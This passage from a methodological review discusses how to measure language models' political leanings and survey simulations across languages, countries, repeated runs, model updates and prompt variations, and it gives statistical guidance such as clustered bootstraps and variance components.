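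Testing for invariance requires several items per attitude and enough respondents in each group, so it can't be done in a study with one question per topic. Even if a questionnaire is invariant among people, it may not be for a model, because the model may connect the items differently. A simpler check is to give the same personas the questionnaire in both languages. *Plausible but Not Valid* (Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė, 2026) did this with workplace questionnaires in Lithuanian and English. The answers differed by an average of 0.26 scale points per item and correlated at 0.889. This is fairly reassuring, although the correlation can be high even when answers in one language are consistently higher. The study had no English-speaking human sample, so it couldn't test invariance among people.

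Refusals can also distort comparisons between languages. When Rigouts Terryn and Bulté asked GPT-4 for a human's perspective without naming a country, it gave valid answers to 91% of the English prompts but only 36% of the Farsi ones. The valid answers in the two languages would therefore be answers to different sets of questions.

### Chinese and American models on each other's publics

Qi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Is DeepSeek a New Voice Among LLMs in Public Opinion Simulation?*, tested whether a model's country of origin matters. They simulated 2,457 respondents to the 2020 American National Election Studies and 2,000 people from Zuobiao, an online survey of political views in China. The main comparison covered two Chinese models, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen2.5, and two American ones, GPT-4o and Llama 3.3. They left out a fifth model, DeepSeek-R1, because an average of 57% of its answers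 were invalid.

On most of the ten questions, DeepSeek-V3 did about as well as the other models. It was the most accurate on abortion in the United States, where it got 53% of answers right and no other model got more than 46%. On a question about capitalism in China, it got 36% right and Qwen2.5 got 54%. The table shows accuracy by group on these two questions.

| Model | Abortion: Democrats | Abortion: Republicans | Capitalism: low income | Capitalism: high income |
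|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 65% | 40% | 14% | 50% |
| Qwen2.5 | 33% | 53% | 55% | 42% |
| GPT-4o | 22% | 60% | 12% | 50% |
| Llama 3.3 | 59% | 33% | 11% | 27% |

Models from the same country didn't consistently simulate the same party better. On abortion, DeepSeek-V3 (Chinese) and Llama 3.3 (American) were better at simulating Democrats, while Qwen2.5 (Chinese) and GPT-4o (American) were better at simulating Republicans. A researcher who had tested only DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o could have concluded that Chinese models are better at simulating Democrats, which the Qwen2.5 result contradicts.

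Qwen2.5 gave the same answer for 99.89% of the low-income Chinese people it simulated, so it almost entirely left out the group's other answers. Its 55% accuracy is practically the share of the group that gave that one answer, and doesn't show much understanding of the group.

When Qi and colleagues translated the prompts for the Chinese survey into Chinese, most models became more accurate on capitalism. Qwen2.5 and GPT-4o also became more accurate on a question about individualism, but accuracy did not improve consistently across topics. The cultural surveys similarly found that switching the language changed the answers without reliably improving them.

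The study can't show whether the models have learned more about the United States than about China. The American personas had eight traits, including party and ideology, while the Chinese ones had only gender, age, education and income. Most of the American questions had three options and the Chinese ones had four, so random guessing would be right more often on the American questions. The Chinese sample also isn't representative of the country, since 83% of its members had a college degree.

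Each topic also rests on a single question. The one about capitalism asks whether a rich person deserves better medical services, and the one about the free market asks whether the state should set the minimum wage. Qwen2.5's advantage on Chinese views of capitalism is therefore limited to one question about health care.

### Policy choices in Chile, France and Brazil

*Language models compress human preference geometry while political structure remains prompt-sensitive* (Fuentes-Jofre and Candia, 2026) contains the most detailed political comparison. It uses data from websites where volunteers chose between pairs of policy proposals, in Chile in 2019 and in France and Brazil around their 2022 presidential elections. Fuentes-Jofre and Candia took 20 choices from each of 1,991 Chilean, 843 French and 434 Brazilian adults and gave the same pairs to models from the open Qwen3, Gemma 4 and Ministral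 3 families. The prompts were in the local language and gave the person's age, sex and position on a left-right scale, and the model had to answer A or B.

In Chile, nine models, each tested at three temperatures, made the same choice as the matched person in 51.0% to 57.1% of cases, where guessing would give 50%. A further test used one model from each family and varied the order of the proposals and whether the prompt gave the person's left-right position. These versions predicted each Chilean's last two choices correctly 53.0% to 61.4% of the time. Picking the proposal that had been more popular in the participants' earlier choices was right 67.9% of the time.

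To measure how much people varied, Fuentes-Jofre and Candia placed people and proposals on a two-dimensional map so that their positions predicted people's choices. They mapped real and simulated people separately, then rotated, moved and rescaled each simulated map to line up its proposals with those on the human map. The variance in the simulated people's positions was 0.4% to 6.2% of the human level in Chile, 8.6% to 10.5% in France and 2.5% to 4.3% in Brazil. Their standard deviations were therefore about 6% to 32% of the human ones. When they refitted the maps from 30 starting points, all 270 simulated maps still had less variance than the human ones.

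Part of this gap comes from the design. The 1,991 Chileans had only 607 different profiles, and a model at a temperature of zero should treat two people with the same profile identically when they see the same pair.

The rescaling may also make the gap look larger. When two sets of proposals don't line up well, the best-fitting scale shrinks the simulated map, which also moves the people on it closer together. If the aligned proposals have a correlation of only 0.2 with the human ones, their variance shrinks to 4% of the human level (0.2²), even if the simulated people were widely spread relative to the proposals. The fit in Chile was poor, with correlations of only 0.02 to 0.14 between the simulated and human distances between proposals. Other studies that measured variation differently also found too little of it, so the direction of the gap is credible, but the exact percentages depend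 heavily on this method.

Reversing the order of the two proposals changed 12.3% to 31.2% of the choices, depending on the country, the model and whether the prompt included the person's left-right position. These models ran at a temperature of zero, so random sampling can't explain the changes.

Another problem was that the original prompts gave the left-right position as a number, such as 3 out of 10, without indicating which end was left. Fuentes-Jofre and Candia later added the labels "extreme left" and "extreme right" and repeated the test with Qwen3-32B.

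| Effect of the labels | Chile | France | Brazil |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choices that changed | 28.1% | 20.5% | 22.4% |
| Rise in agreement with the matched person, in points | 4.2 | 3.1 | 3.7 |
| Match with the real left-right divide, before labels | −0.44 | 0.49 | 0.41 |
| Match with the real left-right divide, after labels | 0.41 | 0.83 | 0.77 |

The last two rows are correlations for the original proposal order. They compare real and simulated people on how much more the right favoured each proposal than the left did. The negative figure for Chile means that the model tended to give the left's preferences to the right and vice versa. Adding labels largely corrected this, so at least part of the model's apparent failure to understand Chilean politics came from an ambiguous prompt.

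The simulated political divisions became much more accurate, but individual predictions improved only slightly. Agreement rose on average, but the effect of the labels depended on the order of the proposals. In France, the labels raised agreement by 12.1 points when the proposals were in one order and lowered it by 6.0 points when they were in the other. In Brazil, they raised it by 13.2 points and lowered it by 5.8. In the original order, the labels increased the simulated variance in France from 10.3% to 28.1% of the human level, but reduced it in Chile from 6.2% to 1.6%. A prompt that improves a simulation in one country may therefore make it worse in another.

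### Why the three countries cannot be ranked

Average agreement was 65.1% to 68.7% in France and 57.2% to 63.6% in Brazil. These figures don't establish that the models are most accurate on French politics, because the surveys differed between countries. Each country had different proposals, 90 in Chile, 120 in France and 67 in Brazil, and the Chilean ones came from an earlier year. Chileans placed themselves on a ten-point scale, while French and Brazilian participants used a five-point one. The participants were volunteers, so the three samples may differ from their national populations in different ways.

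Some sets of choices are also easier to predict than others. The map fitted to real people's earlier choices correctly predicted their last two choices 66% of the time in Chile, 77% in France and 78% in Brazil. A language model could therefore agree with more French than Chilean participants without containing more information about France. The percentages for variance are also hard to compare between countries, because each one is relative to how much people varied in that country.

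The French and Brazilian data pose another difficulty because the published files always list the participant's chosen proposal first. A model that always answered A, the first option, would agree with every participant in that order and with none in the reverse order. When the prompt included French participants' left-right position, Gemma 4 12B agreed with them 77.8% of the time in the published order and 58.7% in the reverse order. Fuentes-Jofre and Candia averaged over both orders, so a model that always answers A scores 50%.

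One suggestion is to translate a fixed set of proposals into Spanish, French and Portuguese while keeping the participants the same, which would isolate the effect of language. To rank countries, researchers would also need comparable samples and a measure of how predictable each public's answers are.

### A check outside politics

Similar problems appear in a survey with no political content. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė had 37 models answer as Lithuanian employees, using the profiles of real people who had completed 68 items about organisational change, engagement and performance at work. Their score, on which higher is better, combines six kinds of similarity to the human data, including the distribution of answers and the correlations between them.

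| Source of the answers | Similarity score |
|---|---|
| Best language model | 0.81 |
| Statistical baseline fitted to other respondents | 0.82 |
| Real answers of the same 100 people | 0.89 |

The baseline, a Gaussian copula, contains no language model. It generates artificial answers with roughly the same distributions and correlations as the data it was fitted to. The comparison favours it in one respect, because those data were other Lithuanians' answers to the same questionnaire. Still, by this measure, anyone who already has such answers would gain little from the best of the 37 models.

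The models did reproduce some differences between groups. Changing a persona's role at work moved the answers by 0.49 human standard deviations, close to the real difference of 0.46. But each simulated person's answers varied too little across items, with a standard deviation of 0.79 against 1.19 for real people. When Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė trained a statistical model on simulated answers and used it to predict real people's answers, it did worse than guessing the average (R² of −0.14, against 0.28 after training on human data).

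The human sample had only 263 people, three quarters of them women, and dates from the first Covid-19 lockdown, so it is weak evidence about Lithuanians in general. The study is useful here because it shows that political stereotypes and the way companies train models to handle politics can't be the only causes of too little variation and misleading relationships between answers.

### What several countries can support

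Finding the same pattern in several countries shows that it isn't peculiar to one of them, but it doesn't show that the pattern holds everywhere. Even if researchers drew k countries at random and found the pattern in all of them, the lower 95% limit for the share of countries with the pattern would be

0.05^(1/k).

This is 37% for three countries, 76% for 11 and 79% for 13. In practice, researchers choose countries for which they have surveys and translators. Wedgwood and colleagues deliberately chose widely spoken languages, and they used English for Kenya, their only sub-Saharan country. Countries that share a language or region also provide less independent evidence, just as items on the same topic do.

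Fuentes-Jofre and Candia's results support the claim that simulated people varied less than real ones in Chile, France and Brazil, but they don't provide a percentage that researchers could apply to Poland or Nigeria. Studies should report each country separately, because an average over three chosen countries doesn't describe any wider population.

The differences between the three countries' simulations prevent a ranking, but they also make the shared low variation more informative. If it appears in all three countries, it can't be due only to the Chilean proposals or the French language. But the simulations used the same models, the same three-trait personas and the same mapping method, and any of those could have produced the pattern everywhere. To test that, researchers need richer personas and a second way of measuring variation in the countries already studied more urgently than they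 need another country.

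## Repeated runs and repeats over time

Asking a model the same question again is the simplest and usually the cheapest way to check a result. Repeats within an hour show how much the answers vary by chance. Repeats months later can also reveal that the company has changed the model. Neither provides evidence about wordings, askers or countries that the researcher hasn't tried.

### What a run measures

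If a model chooses an option with a probability of 70%, the share of runs in which it does so will vary from one batch to the next. The standard error of that share is √(p(1 − p)/n), the same formula as for a sample of items, but with n as the number of runs.

| Runs | Standard error | Chance that the option fails to win a majority |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.46 | 30% |
| 10 | 0.145 | 15% |
| 100 | 0.046 | Under 0.01% |

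One run is unreliable for a single item, but an average over many items is more reliable because the chance errors partly cancel. With one run on each of 62 such items, the standard error of the average share is 0.058. The early studies that very likely asked each Political Compass question only once could therefore have recorded many unrepresentative answers and still placed the model roughly where more runs would have.

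All runs of one prompt draw on the same set of probabilities, so repeating it a thousand times only makes the estimate of those probabilities more precise. Surveying a thousand people is different because people differ from one another in lasting ways, and each one adds information about the public. In the earlier example about taxing the rich, a thousand runs of each wording would reduce both standard errors to about 0.016 but leave the 0.15 gap between the wordings unchanged.

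The formula also assumes that every run starts a new conversation. If the model's previous answers are in its context, it may repeat them, and 100 answers may contain little more information than one. Greedy decoding only hides the spread between runs, and the differences between wordings remain.

### Keeping each item's runs together

Most studies have several items with several runs each, and counting every answer as a separate observation can make the results look more precise than they are. Suppose a model answers 62 items 100 times each, and always takes the left-wing side on 37 items and the right-wing side on 25. The left-wing share is 60%. Because the repeats never differ, the study contains only 62 distinct results, and the 95% interval should run from about 47% to 72%. Treating the 6,200 answers as independent would give an interval from about 58% to 61%.

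A clustered bootstrap avoids this mistake. The researcher draws 62 items at random from the list, with replacement, so some items can appear more than once and others not at all. Each time an item is drawn, the researcher includes all 100 of its runs. The researcher then calculates the left-wing share in this new set, repeats the procedure several thousand times, and takes the middle 95% of the results as the interval.

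For a claim about these 62 items only, the researcher should keep all of them and resample the runs within each one. The resulting interval has zero width in this example, which is correct because more runs with the same prompts would apparently give the same answers.

### Sampling answers or reading probabilities

A researcher who can read a model's answer probabilities can get them from one request instead of estimating them from hundreds of runs. If the answer is a single letter, these probabilities equal the shares that each answer would receive over an unlimited number of runs at a temperature of 1.

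Reading the answer probabilities from a single run doesn't work when the model reasons before it answers. Suppose its reasoning leads to "agree" in 70% of runs and to "disagree" in the rest, and that the model is almost certain of its answer once it has reasoned. The probabilities at the end of one run would then be 99% for one side or the other, and only repeated runs would reveal the 70%.

Even without reasoning, token probabilities and generated answers can give different results, as Ahnert and colleagues' comparison of eight methods showed.

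### How many runs are enough

Libovický tested how the usual shortcuts affect comparisons of language models with the World Values Survey. The study used four small open models (7 to 9 billion parameters) and 143 survey questions in English, German and Czech. The models answered either with a bare number or with step-by-step reasoning followed by a number. Libovický generated the answers once by greedy decoding and many times by sampling, at a temperature of 0.7 and only from the most probable tokens that together made up 90% of the probability.

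The table shows the mean squared difference from American averages for the English questions. For comparison, the figure is 0.009 between the United States and Britain and 0.069 between Germany and Iran.

| Model | Number only, greedy | Number only, sampled | Reasoning first, greedy | Reasoning first, sampled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 0.098 | 0.073 | 0.088 | 0.059 |
| Mistral | 0.094 | 0.041 | 0.188 | 0.022 |
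| EuroLLM | 0.165 | 0.059 | 0.130 | 0.125 |
| Qwen 2.5 | 0.082 | 0.074 | 0.199 | 0.062 |

Sampling brought the models closer to Americans than greedy decoding did in all eight comparisons. With reasoning, greedy decoding put Mistral further from Americans than Germans are from Iranians, while sampling put it about as close to Americans as one Western country is to another. With sampling, reasoning before answering brought three of the four models closer to Americans but doubled EuroLLM's distance.

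Part of the gain from sampling comes from averaging. Suppose a model answers 10 on a ten-point scale in 60% of runs and 5 in the rest, and people average 7. Greedy decoding gives 10, which is 3 points too high, while the sampled average of 8 is only 1 point too high. The sampled average describes the model better, but averages near the middle of a scale are often close to human averages, whatever produced them. A low squared difference is therefore weak evidence that a model shares people's values.

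Libovický also tested how many samples the estimates needed to stabilise, using Llama 3 and the American data. The mean squared difference needed about 100, and the Kullback-Leibler divergence needed several hundred. Yet of the 25 earlier studies that Libovický lists, 15 sampled their answers, and ten of those drew ten or fewer per question, including seven that drew only one.

Using too few runs makes these measures noisy and also makes the model look too different from people. If a researcher averages n runs and squares the difference from the human average, random variation adds an average of the variance of the answers divided by n. With a standard deviation of 0.2 on a 0-to-1 scale, this adds 0.04 for a single run, more than four times the difference between Americans and Britons, and 0.0004 for a hundred runs.

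The divergence needs more runs because it depends on the share of every option, including the rare ones. For K options, chance adds roughly

(K − 1)/(2n).

On a ten-point scale, the error is 0.045 with 100 runs and 0.009 with 500. The divergence between the United States and Britain is only 0.07, so an error of 0.045 would matter.

Libovický recommends at least 100 samples, which is sensible for models like these, but the right number depends on how much the answers vary. If a model gives one option 99% of the time, even ten runs have a standard error of only 0.03. A pilot with 20 runs per item is usually enough to tell whether a study needs hundreds.

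### Matching averages with the wrong relations between answers

Earlier comparisons showed that simulated answers can match people's average answers without matching the links between their opinions. The squared difference and the divergence both treat each question separately, so neither can detect this mismatch.

Suppose half of a country supports each of two policies. In the survey, 40% of people support both, 40% support neither, 10% support only the first and 10% support only the second, which gives a correlation of 0.6 between support for the two policies. In a model's runs, 10% support both, 10% support neither, 40% support only the first and 40% support only the second. The runs match the public's level of support for each policy, but the correlation is −0.6.

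Libovický's self-correlation distance measures this kind of error. It starts with the correlation between every pair of questions, calculated across people for the survey and across runs for the model. It then combines the differences:

D = √(Σ (rᵢⱼ − hᵢⱼ)²),

where rᵢⱼ is the model's correlation between questions i and j, hᵢⱼ is the human one, and the sum covers all pairs. The published values must include some rescaling, because they are too small for a sum over 143 questions, so only comparisons between them mean anything.

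The distance between human populations ranged from 0.64 (China and Iran) to 0.95 (the United States and Iran). The four models were 1.17 to 2.13 away from Americans. Mistral with reasoning and sampling had matched the American averages best, but it was 1.62 away, and its answers were much more strongly correlated overall than people's. Llama 3 with reasoning had correlations of about the right overall strength but was still 1.29 away, so many of the correlations must have been between the wrong questions.

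The measure depends on treating each run as one respondent, an assumption Libovický states. Each run was a single conversation containing the whole questionnaire, so the model could see its earlier answers. A run that happened to start with high numbers may have continued with high numbers, which would create correlations unrelated to values. But if every question had its own prompt and there were no personas, nothing would connect the answers in a run, and the correlations would be close to zero.

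Chance also inflates the distance. A correlation calculated from 100 runs has a standard error of up to about 0.1, compared with 0.02 for one from the 2,596 Americans in the survey. Libovický's test of how many samples are enough covered only the other two measures, so researchers who use the distance should check separately that it has stabilised.

### Intervals that are narrow and wrong

Adding more answers to a simulated sample only brings the estimate closer to what the model would say on average, which may not be what people say. A sample of 1,000 simulated answers is therefore not equivalent to a survey of 1,000 people, even though each answer comes from a different persona. Suppose 40% of the public supports a policy and 60% of the simulated public does. The table shows the usual 95% interval if the simulated share comes out at exactly 60%.

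| Simulated answers | Interval | Contains the true 40%? |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 30–90% | Yes |
| 23 | 40–80% | Just |
| 100 | 50–70% | No |
| 1,000 | 57–63% | No |

With few answers the interval is too wide to be useful, and with many it is precise about the wrong number. Huang, Wu and Wang (2025), in *How Many Human Survey Respondents is a Large Language Model Worth?*, therefore choose the number of answers according to how well the model has matched people on other questions. For a 95% interval on a yes-or-no question, their method has five steps:

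1. Collect questions that resemble the new one and that people from the target population have already answered.
2. Have the model answer each of them many times, using the same prompt and the same mix of personas as for the new question.
3. For each question, build an interval from the first simulated answer, then from the first two, and so on. Check each interval for the human average.
4. Find the largest number of answers for which the intervals miss the human average on no more than 2.5% of the questions. The same must hold for every smaller number.
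5. Simulate that many answers to the new question and report the resulting interval.

The limit is 2.5% instead of 5% because the human averages also come from samples. When an interval misses the true average, the sample average will be farther from the interval than the true average about half the time. The other half of the time it will be closer, and the interval may include it, in which case the miss isn't counted. The true number of misses could therefore be up to about twice the number observed.

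Huang and colleagues also widen every interval by a fixed factor. Without this factor, an interval centred on the wrong value could fall short of 95% reliability no matter how few answers it used.

The method works with any model, because it uses few answers from a poor one and gives a wide interval. The chance that the interval contains the truth is at least about 95% minus √(2/m), where m is the number of earlier questions. This lower limit is 88% with 385 questions and 75% with 50. It applies on average across questions of the same kind, so a pollster can't rely on it for one unusual question.

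For their public opinion test, Huang and colleagues took 385 questions, each answered by at least 400 people, from the Pew collection that Santurkar and colleagues had used. According to the summary of *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM-Based Survey Simulations*, the conference version of the work, the models' answers were no more informative than those of 60 randomly chosen Americans on these questions, and barely as informative as those of ten students on school mathematics problems. Thousands of simulated answers can thus contain less information about the public than a small poll. A poll of 60 people has a margin of error of up to 13 percentage points.

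An error of 20 points, as in the table above, is typical of a poll of about six people, while a poll of about 96 typically has an error of 5 points.

The method needs human data, which limits where it is useful. An estimate for Ohio requires earlier answers from people in Ohio, and there are no suitable earlier questions for a proposal unlike anything in previous surveys. The chosen number also applies only to one model with one prompt, so a researcher has to repeat the procedure after changing either. The method can't help with a model's own political leaning, because there is no human average for the interval to contain.

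### Repeating a study after an update

Bisbee and colleagues, whose simulated Americans had matched real ones on average but not within groups, gave GPT-3.5 the same prompt in April, June and July 2023. Each time, the model rated the same social and political groups from 0 to 100. The researchers then fitted a line relating the later ratings to the April ones. Identical ratings would give a slope of 1, but chance alone flattens the slope because unusually high or low ratings tend to be followed by more ordinary ones. To allow for this, they compared the result with random resamples of the April data.

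The June slope was 0.93, which was not distinguishable from chance. In July the line was much flatter, because the coldest ratings had risen and the warmest had fallen by less. OpenAI had upgraded the default version of GPT-3.5 on 25 June, between the second and third runs. With the same prompt and product name, a researcher who started in July would have found less hostility between groups than one who started in April.

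More recent comparisons of releases also show changes that don't follow a steady trend. *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (2026) scored models on whether they treated politically opposed requests with similar sentiment and helpfulness. GPT-5 scored 64.7%, GPT-5.1 52.1%, GPT-5.2 43.0% and GPT-5.5 57.2%, so GPT-5's score would have been a poor guide to GPT-5.2's. xAI's Grok fell from 67.5% (4.1 Fast) to 48.4% (4.3), while Anthropic's Claude Opus rose from 44.4% (4.1) to 51.8% (4.7).

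A model's average position can also stay the same between versions while its answers to particular users change. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (Timoneda, 2026) compared Grok 3 with Grok 4.3 in conversations about abortion with users who had revealed their politics. The older version adapted its answers to both liberals and conservatives, while the newer one adapted only to conservatives. The paper reports that the average position stayed flat, but it also describes the newer version as significantly more conservative. Either way, a test that didn't reveal the user's politics could have missed the change in how the model adapted.

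Updating a model doesn't always change its survey results. In *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models*, moving to a newer version of Llama had little effect on how widely personas' answers were spread across the political map. *Evaluating Biases in Large Language Models Over Time* (2026) found that political biases in OpenAI's GPT models both persisted and changed form across updates. Researchers can't know in advance which results will hold for a new version, so they need to repeat the study with each version they want to describe.

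### Changes that nobody announces

In *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms*, Vasilyev (2026) repeated a set of questions often enough to compare chance variation with change over time. For 30 days from 13 September 2026, five chatbot configurations judged 40 actions by US presidents on a scale from −5 to 5, along with 15 hypothetical reforms. Each configuration answered twice a day through its company's consumer app. The table shows the average difference between two scores for the same presidential action.

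| Comparison | Difference in points |
|---|---|
| Same model, same day, identical prompt | 0.27–0.55 |
| Same model, next day, actions in a new order | 0.08–0.20 more |
| Same model, 25 days apart instead of one | A further 0.06–0.14, except Mistral |
| Different models, same day | 0.67–0.88, except two settings of one model |

Most of the increase from one day to the next probably came from the new order, since one day's news can hardly alter the effects of a law passed years ago. The design can't prove this, because the order and the date always changed together. But the drift over the rest of the month was small for every model except Mistral.

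These averages hide some abrupt changes. On five days between 15 and 21 September, both settings of Claude Opus 5 gave more neutral scores. The share of actions they scored as zero, normally no more than 2.5%, rose to 8% in one setting and 14% in the other. This ended on 22 September, the day Anthropic released Opus 5.5, and nothing in the app had indicated a change. The average size of Mistral's scores fell from 3.20 to 2.50 after the company moved the account to a new version of its app. Claude Sonnet 5 wrote longer comments and rated the reforms as less contested on exactly the six days when it gave a different date for the end of its training data.

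Each configuration made 110 judgments a day, but Vasilyev tested the changes using one value per day. For Sonnet, the test compared the six unusual days with all 475,020 ways of choosing six days out of 29. Counting every judgment separately would have repeated the mistake of treating 6,200 answers to 62 items as independent. For the same reason, a hundred runs in one afternoon provide only one observation of how the service behaves from day to day. A researcher who tested Opus 5 only on one of its unusual days could not have discovered that the results were unusual, however many runs they made.

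Changes in the news make drift harder to interpret, particularly when a model can search the web. In *Large-Scale, Longitudinal Study of Large Language Models During the 2024 US Election*, Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2025) asked some questions whose answers might depend on campaign events and others whose answers shouldn't. If answers to the latter change, the likely cause is the model or the software around it. They put more than 12,000 prompts to 12 models almost daily from July to November 2024 and found gradual drift and sudden shifts. Some shifts coincided with announced updates, and others had no known explanation.

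*Changing Tunes*, a 2026 workshop paper, tracked how models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI answered 200 political questions each week for 36 weeks. The answers generally stayed neutral but drifted slightly to the right, often when a new version came out. They also became more hedged. The two trends may be connected, since hedging a left-of-centre answer moves it to the right even if the model never argues for a right-wing position.

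A researcher has to rule out chance before attributing a difference to drift. If a model chooses an option in 70 of 100 runs in March and 60 of 100 in June, the difference is 0.10 and its standard error is 0.067, so the model may not have changed. With 1,000 runs on each occasion and the same difference, the standard error would be 0.021 and the change would be clear. A researcher can't do this calculation with only one run from March.

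### What a later researcher needs to know

Once a chatbot has changed, researchers can't go back and put new questions to the earlier version. Metaxa and Engler (2026) point out in *We Need Ongoing Monitoring of AI and Political Information* that even when the model stays the same, its answers may depend on the system prompt, the filters around it, the user's stored information and the web pages it finds. Their weekly monitoring suggested that GPT-5 refused more prompts about abortion in September 2025, while the Texas legislature was debating abortion medication, and that refusals returned to normal a week later. They could see this change only because they had weekly records, and they don't claim that the debate caused it.

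Studies of simulated respondents usually report only one version of each model, according to *Probable but Not Valid* (2026), an audit of models as survey respondents. A useful record would include much more than these studies report.

| What to record | What could otherwise go wrong |
|---|---|
| Dated model version and reasoning setting | One product name may cover several versions |
| App or developer interface, system prompt, search and memory | The same model may answer differently in each |
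| Full prompts, option order and personas | A small edit may look like drift |
| Temperature, other decoding settings and number of runs | Nobody can tell how much of a difference is chance |
| Date and time of each answer | A change lasting a few days may go unnoticed |
| Complete answers, including refusals and blanks | Nobody can reclassify the answers later |
| Version and instructions of any model used as a grader | A change in the grader may look like a change in the tested model |

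A complete record still doesn't help if the company has withdrawn the model. Open models avoid that problem because researchers can keep a copy of the exact version they tested, although Bisbee and colleagues note that running a large one takes expensive hardware and more programming skill. With a closed model, the best time to compare the old and new versions is while both are available. A researcher can then give both the same prompts on the same day, so that neither the date nor the news can explain any difference in their answers. When OpenAI upgraded GPT-3.5 in June 2023, it promised to keep the original available until September, which left less than three months for such a comparison.

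## Separating the sources of variability

A model's political score can change with the items, the wording, the language, the run and who appears to be asking. A researcher who has varied several of these still has to publish one figure with one margin of error. To calculate that margin, the researcher needs to know how much each source adds to the spread of the results, because extra runs, wordings and items each reduce a different part of the error.

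### Spread within and between configurations

Suppose a researcher picks a configuration C at random from those a study could have used, gives the model the questionnaire once, and gets a score Y. Let m(C) be the average score this configuration would give over unlimited runs, and μ the average over all configurations. The distance between the score and μ then splits into two parts:

Y − μ = [Y − m(C)] + [m(C) − μ].

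Squaring this and averaging over configurations and runs gives the square of each part plus a term that multiplies the parts together. That term averages zero, because the runs within any configuration average m(C). The rest is the law of total variance:

Var(Y) = E[Var(Y | C)] + Var(E[Y | C]).

In words, the total variance is the average spread within a configuration plus the spread between the configurations' averages.

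For example, suppose a model is scored on a scale where −1 is furthest left. Its average score is −0.6 under one wording and −0.2 under another, and single runs of either wording have a standard deviation of 0.1. The variance within wordings is then 0.01. Each wording's average is 0.2 from the overall average of −0.4, so the variance between wordings is 0.04. Averaging a hundred runs of one wording reduces the variance within wordings to 0.0001 but doesn't change the variance between them, so the typical error in estimating the overall average is still about 0.2.

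### A variance component for each source

The spread between configurations can have several causes. Generalizability theory, which the psychologist Lee Cronbach and colleagues set out in 1972, estimates a separate variance component for each. Researchers have long used it in language testing, where a candidate's mark can depend on the examiner, the task and the day. From the components, they can predict how precise other designs would be, such as one with fewer examiners and more tasks.

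The simplest version for a political questionnaire pairs every prompt with every item. A prompt here means the template around the item, including the instruction, the option order and the labels. The score for one answer is the overall average plus four effects, each with its own variance component.

| Component | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Prompts, σ²ₚ | Some prompts move all the answers left or right |
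| Items, σ²ᵢ | The model's answers are further left on some items than on others |
| Prompts by items, σ²ₚᵢ | A prompt moves the answers to some items more than others |
| Runs, σ²ᵣ | The same prompt and item give different answers |

With nₚ prompts, nᵢ items and nᵣ runs of each combination, the variance of the average score is

Var = σ²ₚ/nₚ + σ²ᵢ/nᵢ + σ²ₚᵢ/(nₚnᵢ) + σ²ᵣ/(nₚnᵢnᵣ),

and its square root is the standard error. The number of runs appears only in the last term, so even an unlimited number of runs would leave the other three untouched.

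Researchers can estimate the components from a pilot study with several prompts, many items and at least two runs of each combination. The run component is the average variance between runs of the same combination. The prompt component is the variance of the prompts' average scores minus (σ²ₚᵢ/nᵢ + σ²ᵣ/(nᵢnᵣ)), the variance those averages would be expected to have even if no prompt had an overall effect. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026), a study of tests that language models grade, uses three runs because a single run can't separate run-to-run noise from the highest-order interaction. Separating the two matters less if the planned study will also use a single run, because both components then have the same divisor.

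### Three ways to spend 6,000 calls

Suppose a pilot study gives variance components of 0.04 for prompts, 0.25 for items, 0.10 for the prompt-by-item interaction and 0.20 for runs. These values are invented. A researcher limited to 6,000 calls to the model could divide them in several ways.

| Prompts | Items | Runs of each | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | 100 | 0.214 |
| 20 | 60 | 5 | 0.079 |
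| 20 | 300 | 1 | 0.054 |

All three designs use the same number of calls, but the standard error with one prompt is four times as large as with 20 prompts and 300 items. Nearly all of that error comes from the prompt component, which a single prompt cannot average out. The exact split matters much less once there are many prompts and items. With one run per combination, the best number of prompts for B calls is approximately √(Bσ²ₚ/σ²ᵢ), or about 31 here. Using 30 prompts and 200 items would reduce the standard error only from 0.054 to 0.051.

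A researcher using the one-prompt design also can't estimate the standard error of 0.214 from the data, because a single prompt provides no information about how much prompts differ. They would see only the spread between items and calculate a standard error of 0.077. If prompt effects are normally distributed, the resulting 95% interval would contain the average over all prompts and items only about 52% of the time. With 600 items instead of 60, the interval would be narrower and would contain that average only about 19% of the time.

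*Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) found this effect in real data from Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote on which of two models gave the better answer. Messing had language models make the same judgments. Confidence intervals from one grading model and one prompt were reasonably accurate with 100 comparisons, but with 2,000 they contained the average over all the graders and prompts only 78% of the time. In applications to safety and political ideology, the usual standard errors were 53% to 70% smaller than the corrected ones.

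The best way to allocate model calls also depends on the task. On MMLU, a test of exam-style questions, Messing found that items accounted for about 80% of the variance in a model's average score and prompt wording for 2.7%, so a researcher should start by adding items. Asking each question three times, instead of allocating calls based on the pilot, made the error 1.6 to 2.4 times as large for the same number of calls. Prompt wording may well matter more for political questions, because they have no correct answer to keep a model's responses stable, but a researcher can only find out by running a pilot with the actual questionnaire.

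### Fixed and random sources

The calculation so far treats prompts and items as random sources, meaning that the ones in the study stand for others the researcher could equally well have used. A source is fixed if the claim covers only what was in the study. For example, Smartvote's questions are fixed when the claim is about Smartvote, but random when it is about Swiss politics.

If the items are fixed, σ²ᵢ/nᵢ drops out of the formula. The prompt-by-item term stays, because a new prompt could still change the answers to those items. If the prompts are fixed too, only the run term remains. The same 6,000 answers therefore have three different standard errors, depending on whether the claim extends to new items and prompts, to new prompts only, or to neither.

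| Design (prompts × items × runs) | Other prompts and items | Other prompts, same items | Same prompts and items |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 × 60 × 100 | 0.214 | 0.204 | 0.006 |
| 20 × 60 × 5 | 0.079 | 0.046 | 0.006 |
| 20 × 300 × 1 | 0.054 | 0.045 | 0.006 |

The last column gives the standard error over runs alone, which is correct only for claims about the model's average on these prompts and items.

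Messing treats models and temperatures as fixed because researchers choose them deliberately. That seems right for most political audits, because the six or eight models in a study are usually the best-known ones rather than a random sample of all language models. A sensible report gives a separate result for each model and treats prompts and items as random sources of variability.

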